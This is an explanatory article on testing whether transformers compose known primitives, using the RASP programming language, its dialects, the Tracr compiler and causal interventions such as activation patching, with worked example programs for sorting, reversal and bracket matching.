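# Testing whether transformers compose known primitives: RASP, Tracr and learned programs

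## Primitives, composition and the RASP language

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed it as an abstract model of what a transformer computes, much as finite-state machines had served for recurrent networks. A RASP program is usually a few lines long and human-readable. Because its lines correspond to parts of the network, it can also serve as a hypothesis that a particular network's weights carry out the same procedure.

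Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often hypothesize that a transformer solves a task by composing primitives. These are simple operations that researchers named in advance, such as "select the positions holding the same token". Such a hypothesis is exact when written as a program in the RASP language, whereas an English version is so vague that a lot of contrary evidence would not refute it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights, so that researchers can compare the hypothesis with a trained network.

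### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, single letters. If each letter is a token, "hello" has five tokens at positions 0 to 4. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also carries information about the token's position. Each position keeps its own vector, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its result to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything earlier layers pass to later ones.

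Information moves between positions only in the attention heads, of which each layer has one or more. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. The dot product of position $i$'s query with position $j$'s key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

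$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, and a high $a_{ij}$ means that position $i$ reads mostly from position $j$. Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are completely separable, and RASP also separates them.

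The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), follows the heads and applies the same function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each vector into a score for every possible output token. In GPT-style language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, but Weiss and colleagues modelled encoders, where every position can read from every other.

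The matrices' entries, called weights, all start out random. In gradient descent, a training program then measures the network's error on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In ordinary training the error depends only on the outputs, so nothing in the process specifies how the network should compute them.

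### RASP's operations on "hello"

The basic object in RASP is the sequence operator, a function that maps an input sequence to another sequence of the same length. Two are built in, `tokens` and `indices`. On the input "hello", `tokens` gives [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` gives [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. They represent the information the network has at each position before its first layer.

An elementwise operation acts on each position independently and corresponds to the feed-forward layer. For example, `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` keeps the letters at even indices and replaces the others with hyphens, which turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

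To bring in information from elsewhere, a program uses `select`. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and it returns a selector, a matrix of trues and falses that has a row for each reading position and a column for each position it might read from. The call `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` selects, for each letter, all positions that hold the same letter:

| Reading position | h (0) | e (1) | l (2) | l (3) | o (4) | Width |
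|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (0) | T | F | F | F | F | 1 |
| e (1) | F | T | F | F | F | 1 |
| l (2) | F | F | T | T | F | 2 |
| l (3) | F | F | T | T | F | 2 |
| o (4) | F | F | F | F | T | 1 |

`aggregate` then takes a selector and a sequence and, for each row, averages the values at the selected positions. With the selector above and `indices` as the values, "h", "e" and "o" each get their own index back, while both l's get the average of 2 and 3, so the result is [0, 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4]. Where a row selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value. Programs use this default, for example, to mark the first appearance of each letter. The selector for this picks out earlier positions that hold the same letter. In "hello" only the second "l" has such a position, so aggregating a constant 1 with default 0 gives [0, 0, 0, 1, 0]. An elementwise test for zero then gives [T, T, T, F, T].

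The last column of the table is RASP's `selector_width`, the number of positions each row selects. For the same-letter selector, it is the histogram of the word, [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. An attention head only averages, so it can't count directly. Weiss and colleagues compute the count from averages as follows.

A RASP program can count how often each letter of "hello" occurs by taking averages. It marks position 0 with a 1 and every other position with a 0, giving [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. It then widens the same-letter selector so that every row also selects position 0, and averages the marks in each row. The row for "h" still selects only position 0 and yields 1. The rows for "e" and "o" each select two positions and yield 1/2, and the row for each "l" selects three and yields 1/3. Inverting these fractions gives the sizes of the widened rows, [1, 2, 3, 3, 2], and subtracting 1 for the added position gives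 [0, 1, 2, 2, 1]. This is wrong only at "h", whose row already selected position 0. A second selector, which keeps position 0 only in rows that originally selected it, yields [1, 0, 0, 0, 0], and adding this corrects the error. The computation takes two heads in one layer, followed by a feed-forward layer for the arithmetic. If the input begins with a special beginning-of-sequence token, the correction is unnecessary and one head is enough.

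Some programs need several layers because one selector depends on the result of another. To reverse a word, a program first computes its length by averaging the same marks over all positions (1/5 for "hello") and inverting the result. It then computes `length - indices - 1`, which is [4, 3, 2, 1, 0], and each position reads the letter at that index, giving "olleh". The head that moves the letters must be in a later layer than the head that finds the length.

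Lindner and colleagues say that a select-aggregate pair "roughly" corresponds to an attention head. The match is inexact because RASP weights all selected positions equally, whereas a real head can weight them unevenly. Softmax weights also always add up to one, so a real head must read from at least one position, while a row of a RASP selector can select none. By design, RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, and whether position $i$ reads from position $j$ can depend only on what those two positions hold, because a transformer's attention scores have the same limit.

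### Circuits and causal interventions

Elhage and colleagues compare the aim of mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. So far, this work has usually produced circuits. The idea goes back to work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom in* (2020), Olah and his co-authors proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit, in current usage, as a collection of components responsible for a particular behaviour, though not necessarily the smallest such collection.

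Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that circuits usually hold only for inputs of one length and one template and do not directly yield a procedure for inputs of any length. By contrast, the reversal program above works unchanged on "hello" and on a fifty-letter word.

Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by changing it and looking at the output. This is a causal intervention, and its most common form is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrite a single component, such as the output of one feed-forward layer, with the saved value. If the scores move from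 "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Everything the two sentences share stays constant, so the experiment does not show which components handle shared information, such as that the answer should be a place.

Patching values from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give a small example in which the two tests produce different results. If component C works only when both A and B deliver the right signal, restoring A alone changes nothing, because B is still wrong, even though A is essential to the mechanism. If either A or B is enough, breaking A alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, takes an unchanged output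 to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere in the network, but the example shows that a single patch is not enough to support that conclusion.

### The claim in four parts

The statement that a transformer composes known primitives bundles four claims. They can fail separately.

**The researchers named the primitives beforehand.** Without this condition, the claim that a transformer composes known primitives is close to empty. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can be translated exactly into their dialect of RASP, provided that one simplifying assumption about a rescaling step holds and the program may contain arbitrary matrices. The resulting program grows exponentially with the size of the network, and reading it would not teach anyone much. A fixed list of primitives gives the claim content. Huang and colleagues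 keep a library of simple matrices and functions, such as "key equals query", and try to replace what the network learned with entries from it. A component that no entry can replace without changing the network's answers counts against the claim. RASP itself does not fully meet this condition, because Weiss and colleagues place no meaningful restriction on elementwise operations. An explanation that puts all the difficult work into one custom function at each position names a primitive only in a formal sense.

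**Each active part of the network carries out one primitive.** In a network that counts letters, the claim might be that a certain head reads evenly from all positions with the same letter. To test this, one can replace the head's output with the exact average that the program prescribes. If the answers change, the head was doing something else or something more. The claim also fails if the head follows the rule on some inputs and a different rule on others. A harder case is the backup head, which is normally idle for a task and takes over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that such heads fit badly with the usual definition of a circuit. They cite an estimate that backup makes up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so a small effect on removal is weak evidence that a part plays no role.

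**The parts are connected as in the program.** A network could contain every component in the program but connect them differently. Ordinary patching cannot always detect this, because changing one component changes everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the change to a single connection. In the reversal program, the head that finds the length has to feed the query of the head that moves the letters. If an experimenter corrupts that connection and the network still reverses "hello", the wiring in the program is wrong, or at least incomplete. An effect along a connection that the program lacks would also refute the proposed wiring.

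A list of primitives would be worth having if the same primitives served several tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue that if a model handles every task in its own way, finding a circuit for each task leaves researchers no better off than having the full model. They compared how GPT-2 Medium completes a sentence about two people with the right name and how it reports the colour of an object from a short list. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 percent) were the same. But in GPT-2 Small, the name-completion circuit had essentially no heads or behaviours in common with a circuit that other researchers had found for judging which number is greater. So reuse happens, but it is far from universal. The 78 percent figure depends on a cut-off (the top 2 percent of heads), and Merullo and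 colleagues admit that they have no exact way to measure overlap. Counting shared heads can also miss shared primitives, since two different heads could perform the same operation.

### Expressible, learnable, implemented

Given a RASP program for a task, we can ask whether any setting of a transformer's weights implements it, whether gradient descent finds such a setting from the available data, and whether a particular trained network works that way. People often assume that a trained network uses the program just because some setting of the weights could implement it.

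A program is expressible if some setting of a transformer's weights carries it out, and a compiler can show this by producing that setting. Training starts from a random setting and reduces error on a finite set of examples. Many settings can give the right outputs on those examples, some by carrying out the program and others by exploiting a regularity that happens to hold in the data, and the error is the same for both. A program must be expressible for training to find it, but because the program plays no part in the error calculation, the fact that it is expressible is not by itself a reason to expect that training will.

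Parity is a case where the first two answers differ. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote programs for it in a language modelled on RASP and compiled them into weights. The compiled networks were right on every test string, at lengths of 21 to 40. The same researchers then trained several kinds of transformer in the ordinary way on strings of up to 20 digits. All of them failed on strings with more ones than any in the training set, even though one of the compiled programs handles any number of ones.

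Whether a given architecture learns a program can also depend on the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a graph (a network of points and links) are connected. The models were almost perfect on random graphs of 20 points like those in training, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on two separate chains of ten points each. Limited capacity does not seem to be the reason, because Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve every graph in which connected points lie at most $3^L$ links apart. For two layers the limit is nine links, which is the length of each chain. They attribute the failure to training graphs with distances beyond the limit. The model cannot solve those graphs by the proper method, and training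 on them favors the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected when both have many links. When trained only on graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the proper method.

*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) reviews more than a dozen earlier results on what transformers can express. It argues that this work often overlooks how a network would learn the solutions from data, and whether the data are sufficient to identify the true algorithm.

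Sorting shows that transformers can express a RASP program, and learn something very like it with an added training signal, yet solve the task another way without that signal. The sorting program that Weiss and colleagues wrote needs two layers, one for each token to count how many tokens are smaller than itself and one to move it to the position with that number. When they added a training signal that rewarded the program's attention patterns, a transformer reached 99.0 percent accuracy with patterns that closely resembled the program's. Without that signal, single-layer transformers still averaged 99.0 percent, and 99.9 percent with a second head, though they had too few layers to run the program. Their attention was spread almost uniformly over the input. Weiss and colleagues conclude that these networks probably counted how often each symbol occurred in the whole input, then used the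 counts to work out which symbol belonged at each position, a method that works because the alphabet was small. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they inferred it from the attention patterns and did not intervene on the network.

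## Writing the program and choosing the dialect

To test whether a transformer composes known primitives, a researcher first writes the proposed composition as a program. The program also gives the number of layers and attention heads that a network needs to run it. Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
reverse = aggregate(select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==), tokens)
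```

On "hey", the marks are [1, 0, 0] and the length is 3, so `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0] and the output is "yeh". Each row selects exactly one position, so RASP passes that letter on unchanged and doesn't have to average letters.

### Reading the network size off a program

Weiss and colleagues find the size of the transformer a program needs by tracing the program from its inputs. Each aggregation becomes an attention head, which must come after everything that produces its inputs. Each elementwise operation goes into the feed-forward part of the earliest layer where its inputs are available. If two aggregations in the same layer use the same selector, one head can do both.

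In the reversal program, the head in layer 1 averages the marks, and the feed-forward part of layer 1 inverts the average and does the subtraction. The head that moves the letters uses that result, so it goes into layer 2. The program therefore has two layers with one head each.

The marks [1, 0, 0] also come from an elementwise operation, which has to run before the first head. The two-layer total doesn't include a layer for this, so the count in effect treats any function of a token and its index as part of the input vectors. Tracr doesn't include these functions in the input vectors. Lindner and colleagues compile a program that computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network marks the x's in its first feed-forward layer and averages the marks in its second attention layer, while the first attention layer does nothing. By the count of Weiss and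 colleagues, one layer would be enough.

The order of operations also matters, because a network whose feed-forward layers all come before its attention heads cannot apply an elementwise operation to the result of any aggregation. Weiss and colleagues use this to explain why Press and colleagues (2020) found that moving the feed-forward layers towards the start made language models worse. The explanation is plausible, but Weiss and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

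The count is an upper bound, since a different program for the same task might need fewer layers. It also leaves out the length of the vectors and the width of the feed-forward layers.

### Double histogram

The double histogram task is to find, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. In "aaabbccdef", "b" and "c" both occur twice, so the answer at every "b" and "c" is 2.

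```
hist  = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))
first = not has_prev(tokens)
same  = select(hist, hist, ==) and select(first, True, ==)
hist2 = selector_width(same)
```

`has_prev` tests whether the same letter occurs earlier in the input, so `first` marks the first appearance of each letter.

| | a | a | a | b | b | c | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hist` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
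| `first` | T | F | F | T | F | T | F | T | T | T |
| `hist2` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For each position, the selector `same` selects positions whose letters are equally frequent, but only where a letter first appears, so that each letter counts once. Without this condition, every "b" would get 4, because both b's and both c's would be counted.

If the input begins with a beginning-of-sequence token, each `selector_width` takes one head. `hist` and `has_prev` do not depend on each other, so their heads fit into layer 1. The head for `hist2` uses both results, so it goes into layer 2. The program therefore has two layers and three heads. Weiss and colleagues list the task as "2, 2" because they report the number of heads in the widest layer.

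### Sorting by counting

If the numbers in a sequence are all different, each number's place in the sorted order is the number of smaller ones.

```
target = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sorted = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For the input 3, 1, 2, the counts of smaller tokens are 2, 0, 1. With positions numbered from 0, the 3 belongs at position 2, the 1 at position 0 and the 2 at position 1. Each position then reads the token whose target equals its own index, which gives 1, 2, 3. The program needs two layers with one head each, plus a second head in layer 1 if there is no beginning-of-sequence token.

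Lindner and colleagues give the same program with `<=` instead of `<`. Each token therefore also counts itself, so the counts become 3, 1, 2 and the program is correct only if positions are numbered from 1. The English description "count the smaller tokens and move each token to that place" does not show this difference.

Repeated numbers need one more condition. On 2, 1, 2 the counts of smaller tokens are 1, 0, 1, so both 2s are assigned to position 1 and position 2 reads nothing. Weiss and colleagues break the tie by also counting equal tokens that come earlier, which gives 1, 0, 2.

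### Copying by induction

The programs so far produce the whole output at once. A GPT-style model can't attend to later tokens and writes one token at a time, so its program has to compute the next token. Suppose the model has to copy a string in which no token repeats. The string and its copy each start with a colon and end with a full stop.

```
mark = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
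next = aggregate(select(mark, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

`mark` gives each position the token before it. `next` finds the earlier position whose mark equals the current token and reads the token there.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | : | 8 | 3 | 4 | . | : | 8 |
| `mark` | none | : | 8 | 3 | 4 | . | : |
| `next` | none | none | none | none | none | 8 | 3 |

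At index 6 the current token is 8. Index 2 has the mark 8 and holds a 3, so the model writes 3. When it reaches the 4, the same lookup finds the full stop and the copy ends. This takes two layers with one head each.

Attention heads that work this way are called induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified them in trained transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) includes an induction function in its program library, but that version uses three select-aggregate pairs in a row. It shifts the tokens by one place, finds the index of the first match, and then fetches the token at that index. Because of the extra step, the function returns a single token even when there are several matches.

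### Several correct programs for one task

Sorting has at least two further solutions that look nothing like counting the smaller tokens.

Bucket sort works if the alphabet is small. One head attends equally to every input position, which gives each position the share of the input that each symbol makes up. Multiplying by the length turns the shares into counts. For 2, 1, 2 over the alphabet {1, 2, 3}, the counts are one 1, two 2s and no 3s. Each position then uses the counts and its own index to compute which symbol belongs there. Position 0 gets the 1, and positions 1 and 2 get the 2s. All the averages use the same selector, so the program needs only one head and one layer. Weiss and colleagues suspect that their one-layer sorting networks use this method.

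Zhou and colleagues give a one-line sorting program for a model that writes its output token by token. The next token is the smallest token in the context that is greater than the current one. If the input is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the model has just written 4, the larger tokens are 12 and 7, so it writes 7. This takes one head, provided that a head may return a minimum as well as an average.

All three programs sort 3, 1, 2 correctly, so a network that does the same could be running any of them. They differ on other inputs. The one-line program skips repeated numbers because it selects only strictly greater numbers. Bucket sort needs a separate count for every symbol, whereas counting the smaller tokens works for an alphabet of any size. The hypothesis that a network sorts by composing primitives is therefore incomplete unless it names the program.

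### What each dialect allows

RASP has several dialects, and they disagree about what counts as a single step.

The subset of RASP that Tracr accepts excludes selectors that combine two conditions with "and" or "or", such as the tie-break for repeated numbers. For "and", Lindner and colleagues show that a head can add up the scores of the two conditions. A pair of positions then scores 2 if it meets both conditions and at most 1 otherwise, so with the scores scaled up, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the pairs that score 2. The same sum fails for "or", because softmax then ignores the pairs that meet only one condition. They prove that, outside some special cases, no other choice of scores works for "or" when the network stores the inputs to the two conditions separately.

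A program can get around the restriction by first joining values into pairs, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. With 26 letters and 100 positions, there are 2,600. To sort lists with repeated values, Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the index to each number, so that no two are equal. This addition requires a feed-forward layer before the counting head, so the model needs an additional layer.

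**RASP-L** is Zhou and colleagues' attempt to limit RASP to what a transformer can easily learn. Values other than indices must be whole numbers from −128 to 127. A program may compare two indices or step from one to the next or previous, but it may not add, subtract or halve them. Zhou and colleagues argue that position vectors that support such arithmetic on inputs of length 20 are unlikely to support it at length 50. The limits on indices also apply to the output of `selector_width`, because a program could use it to rebuild the indices by counting all earlier positions.

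Yang and Chiang introduced **C-RASP**, a dialect for counting, in 2024. According to Huang and colleagues, its programs produce only counts and true/false values, and its attention is uniform.

**D-RASP** is the dialect into which Huang and colleagues translate trained networks. Its attention uses softmax, so the weights can be unequal.

| Dialect | What attention may do | What positions may do | What the dialect forbids |
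|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | Select by any true/false condition on two positions, combine conditions, average the selected values equally | Act as ordinary numbers, with any arithmetic | Loops that depend on the input; unequal weights |
| Subset for Tracr | Select by one condition on one key and one query, each with a finite list of values; average equally | Act as labels up to a fixed maximum length, with any function of a label | Combined selectors; inputs without a beginning-of-sequence token |
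| RASP-L | Read from the current and earlier positions; return an average, minimum or maximum | Compare order; step to the next or previous index | Index arithmetic; values outside −128 to 127; comparing the results of two `selector_width` calls |
| C-RASP | Count the positions that meet a condition, with equal weights | No separate position variable | Intermediate values other than counts and true/false |
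| D-RASP | Weigh the current and earlier positions unequally, using any matrix of scores | Act as labels up to a fixed maximum length, with any matrix of scores between labels | Rows that read from nowhere; inputs beyond the maximum length |

The dialect determines which of the programs above can be written. RASP-L rules out the reversal program because it computes `length - indices - 1`. It also rules out the program that counts smaller tokens, because a position can't attend to later tokens and the program compares a `selector_width` result with an index. RASP-L does allow the one-line sort, which RASP lacks because it can't take a minimum over the selected values in one step.

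Whether a task has a simple program can depend on the dialect, as it does for copying a string with repeated tokens. Induction fails here because the current token may have several successors. A RASP program can instead find the index of the full stop that ends the original string and subtract it from the current index to get the position to copy from. In ": a b a . :" the full stop is at index 4 and the current index is 5, so the program reads index 1 and writes "a". At index 6 it reads index 2 and writes "b". This takes a composition of two heads in RASP, but RASP-L doesn't allow the subtraction, and Zhou and colleagues count the task among those without a simple RASP-L program.

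Two dialects can also compute the same functions in different steps. Huang and colleagues prove that if D-RASP rounds its results, drops the position variable and restricts its score matrices to certain values, it computes exactly the functions that C-RASP computes. A D-RASP program might use one unevenly weighted average for a task where the C-RASP program would have to build the result from counts.

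### A language too poor for the network

In the Dyck-2 task, the input is a string of two kinds of brackets, such as "({})()". After each symbol, the network outputs whether the string so far is balanced, could still become balanced, or is already wrong. The nesting depth is the number of openers minus the number of closers, and it must never fall below zero. Each closer must also be the same kind as its opener, so an attention head has to find that opener.

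The opener is the last one at the closer's depth. A RASP selector can express "an earlier opener at the same depth", but it can't pick the last of several, because it gives them all equal weight. Weiss and colleagues work around this by numbering the brackets at each depth:

| | ( | { | } | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number at that depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

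Each closing bracket then reads from the bracket at the same depth whose number is one less than its own. The final ")" is number 4 at depth 1, so it reads from number 3, the "(" next to it. This program needs four layers, with up to two heads per layer.

Weiss and colleagues then add a hypothetical operation, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions. If the score is the index, each closer reads directly from the last opener at its depth, so the numbering is unnecessary and the program shrinks to three layers with one head each.

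A real attention head can closely approximate this, because softmax can put nearly all the weight on the highest score. So the best solution known to Weiss and colleagues can't be written in RASP, even though a transformer could implement it. A researcher limited to RASP would overestimate how large a network the task needs. If a trained three-layer network used the shorter method, that researcher would have no program to match it and might conclude that the network was not composing simple steps.

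D-RASP fills this gap with unequal weights. In a sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a trained network, a head gives its highest scores to numbers slightly greater than the current one and lower scores to numbers much greater than it. This is a soft version of `select_best`.

Zhou and colleagues note that RASP and RASP-L are also ill-suited to numerical methods such as linear regression, which involve operations on large matrices of fractions. Lindner and colleagues point out that language models output probabilities, and that RASP cannot represent the many components that make some next tokens more likely and others less so.

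### When any function counts as a primitive

RASP places no limits on elementwise operations. Weiss and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate practically any function. But if any function can be a primitive, a program with one head can solve every task.

For the input 3, 1, 2 again, multiplying the token at index $i$ by $10^i$ gives 3, 10 and 200. One head averages these over all positions and gets 71. Multiplying by the length, which the same head can supply, gives 213. Every position now holds the whole input in one number, since the digits of 213 from right to left are 3, 1, 2. A single elementwise operation can then compute the right output from 213 and the position's index, whether the task is to sort the input, reverse it or test if 213 is prime.

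This is a legal RASP program with one layer and one head, but its last function does all the work.

Nobody would seriously propose packing the whole input into one number, but bucket sort also leaves much of the computation to its elementwise operation. Its head only averages, and the elementwise operation decides which symbol goes where. The programs differ in how many different inputs their elementwise operations must tell apart. When sorting 20 digits with the program that counts smaller tokens, the operation that turns an average into a count has about 20 possible inputs. Bucket sort has about 10 million possible combinations of counts, and the program that packs the whole input into one number has $10^{20}$ possible inputs. The bucket sort figure overstates the difficulty, because running totals and comparisons can replace a lookup table. A researcher who proposes bucket sort as a composition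 of primitives should write out those totals and comparisons as separate steps.

Bucket sort also implies that the order of the input has no influence on the output after the first head, and an experiment could refute this prediction. The packing program gives no such prediction, because all the information in the input reaches every position.

The dialects deal with the problem in different ways:

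- RASP-L blocks the packing program outright, since 213 is out of range and powers of ten at each index count as index arithmetic. Any function of one value has at most 256 possible inputs. Zhou and colleagues concede that some of these restrictions may seem contrived.
- Tracr would allow the program in principle, but it needs to know every value that an operation can receive, and for 20 digits no computer could hold the resulting network. The layer and head count would still be tiny.
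- D-RASP allows any function. Where no entry in their library fits, Huang and colleagues inspect the function's inputs and outputs.

The sorting program from Huang and colleagues contains a function of this last type. From its behaviour on twelve sample inputs, they concluded that it picks out the largest entry of a vector, much as one of their library functions does. It also signals the end of the output when no entry stands out. The description is readable and probably right, but they arrived at it after looking at the network, so for that step the network is not composing a primitive they had named in advance.

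## Compiling the program into weights

Counting layers and heads gives the size of a network that could run a program, but not the numbers in its matrices. Tracr supplies those numbers in six steps. The result is a compiled model, a transformer whose weights come from a calculation on the program and not from training. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the steps with the program for the share of tokens so far that are "x":

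```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1]. The selector `prevs` picks every position up to and including the current one, so the output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

### The graph and the possible values

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation and arrows from inputs to results. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `indices` and `is_x`.

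In the second step, Tracr lists every value that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. For example, `is_x` can only be 0 or 1, and on inputs of up to three tokens `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr uses simple rules to find these values, so a list may contain values that never occur.

Tracr needs the lists because it stores most variables as one-hot codes, which have one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the actual value and 0 in the others. These variables are categorical. A numerical variable takes up a single dimension, which holds the number itself. Variables are categorical by default, but the programmer can make them numerical. With a maximum length of 100, `indices` needs 100 dimensions as a categorical variable and one as a numerical variable.

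### From a selector to an attention head

In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately into a block of weights. Select-aggregate pairs become attention heads. Tracr describes a head in a form that Elhage and colleagues introduced, with two matrices instead of separate ones for queries, keys, values and output. If $x_i$ is the residual stream vector at position $i$, written as a row, then

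$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top})}{\sum_m \exp(x_i W_{QK}\, x_m^{\top})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

where $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$ and $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ writes the head's result back into the residual stream. The QK matrix determines where the head reads, and the OV matrix determines what it copies and into which dimensions.

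With one-hot codes, Tracr can write a selector into the QK matrix as a table. For `prevs`, it puts a 1 in the row for index $i$ and the column for index $j$ wherever $j \le i$. The four positions of "xacx" give ten 1s, and every other entry is zero.

To handle empty selector rows, which softmax cannot reproduce, Tracr requires every input to begin with a beginning-of-sequence token and adds an entry of 1/2 that lets every position read from it. This is less than the score of a selected position and more than the score of an unselected one, so the head falls back on the start token only if the selector picks nothing. Finally, Tracr multiplies the matrix by 100. At the "c" in "xacx", the head then computes:

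| Position read | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before scaling | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score after scaling | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | ≈ 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | ≈ 0 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted average of the last row is 1/3, as the program specifies. The start token gets a weight of about $6\times10^{-23}$. Without the scaling, each of the three selected positions would get only about a quarter of the weight, and the rest would go to the start token and the last "x".

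`aggregate` becomes the OV matrix. In this program, the matrix has a single nonzero entry, which copies the average of the `is_x` dimension into the `frac_prevs` dimension. If the values are categorical, the OV matrix copies a whole one-hot code, and the head must read from only one position. Otherwise, averaging the codes for "a" and "c" would give half of each, which is not the code for any letter.

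### Lookup tables, steps and selector width

Elementwise operations become feed-forward blocks. Each block multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies the new vector by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's hidden units.

When the input is categorical, the block is a lookup table with one hidden unit for each possible value. The one-hot code activates exactly one unit, and the second matrix maps that unit to its output. For `is_x`, the unit for "x" writes a 1 and the other units write nothing. A function of two variables needs a unit for each pair of values. For example, a unit that computes $\text{relu}(a+b-1)$ is active only if both $a$ and $b$ are 1. Tracr builds functions of three or more variables by nesting functions of two.

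When the input is a number, no code switches on a particular unit. Tracr instead divides the number line into intervals around the values it listed in the second step, and assigns an output to each interval. Two ReLU units are enough for a boundary at $t$:

$$\text{relu}(s(x-t)+1)-\text{relu}(s(x-t))$$

This function is 0 up to $t-1/s$, rises linearly to 1 at $t$, and stays at 1. Adding up such steps gives a piecewise-linear approximation of any function. The approximation is exact at the listed values as long as none of them falls on a slope. Its behaviour between them does not matter because those inputs never occur.

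The `selector_width` operation combines a head with a feed-forward block. It counts by averaging marks, as in the "hello" example, with only the start token marked. Tracr raises the start token's entry from 1/2 to 1 so that every position reads from it. In the sorting program with `<=`, the averages for the input 3, 1, 2 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3. The feed-forward block computes $1/x-1$ to get the counts 3, 1 and 2, and writes them as one-hot codes because the next selector compares them with the indices.

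The averages get closer together as the counts grow. Counts of 99 and 100 give 1/100 and 1/101, which differ by about 0.0001, so the step between them has to be very steep. A transformer that stores its numbers with low precision could fail to distinguish the two averages.

### Layers, dimensions and matrices

In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers. It measures the longest path from the inputs to each node, which limits the layers the node can go into, and then merges blocks that can run at the same time. Finding the smallest network would be a hard optimization problem, so Lindner and colleagues use rules that give a correct but sometimes unnecessarily deep network.

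In Tracr's architecture, attention and feed-forward layers alternate, starting with attention, so the compiled fraction program has four layers. The first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer are idle and add only zeros to the residual stream. A longer program can use the idle layers without adding new ones. For example, a program that computes the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets also compiles to four layers. The first feed-forward layer marks both kinds of bracket, the second attention layer averages each set of marks, and the last feed-forward layer subtracts the second average from the first.

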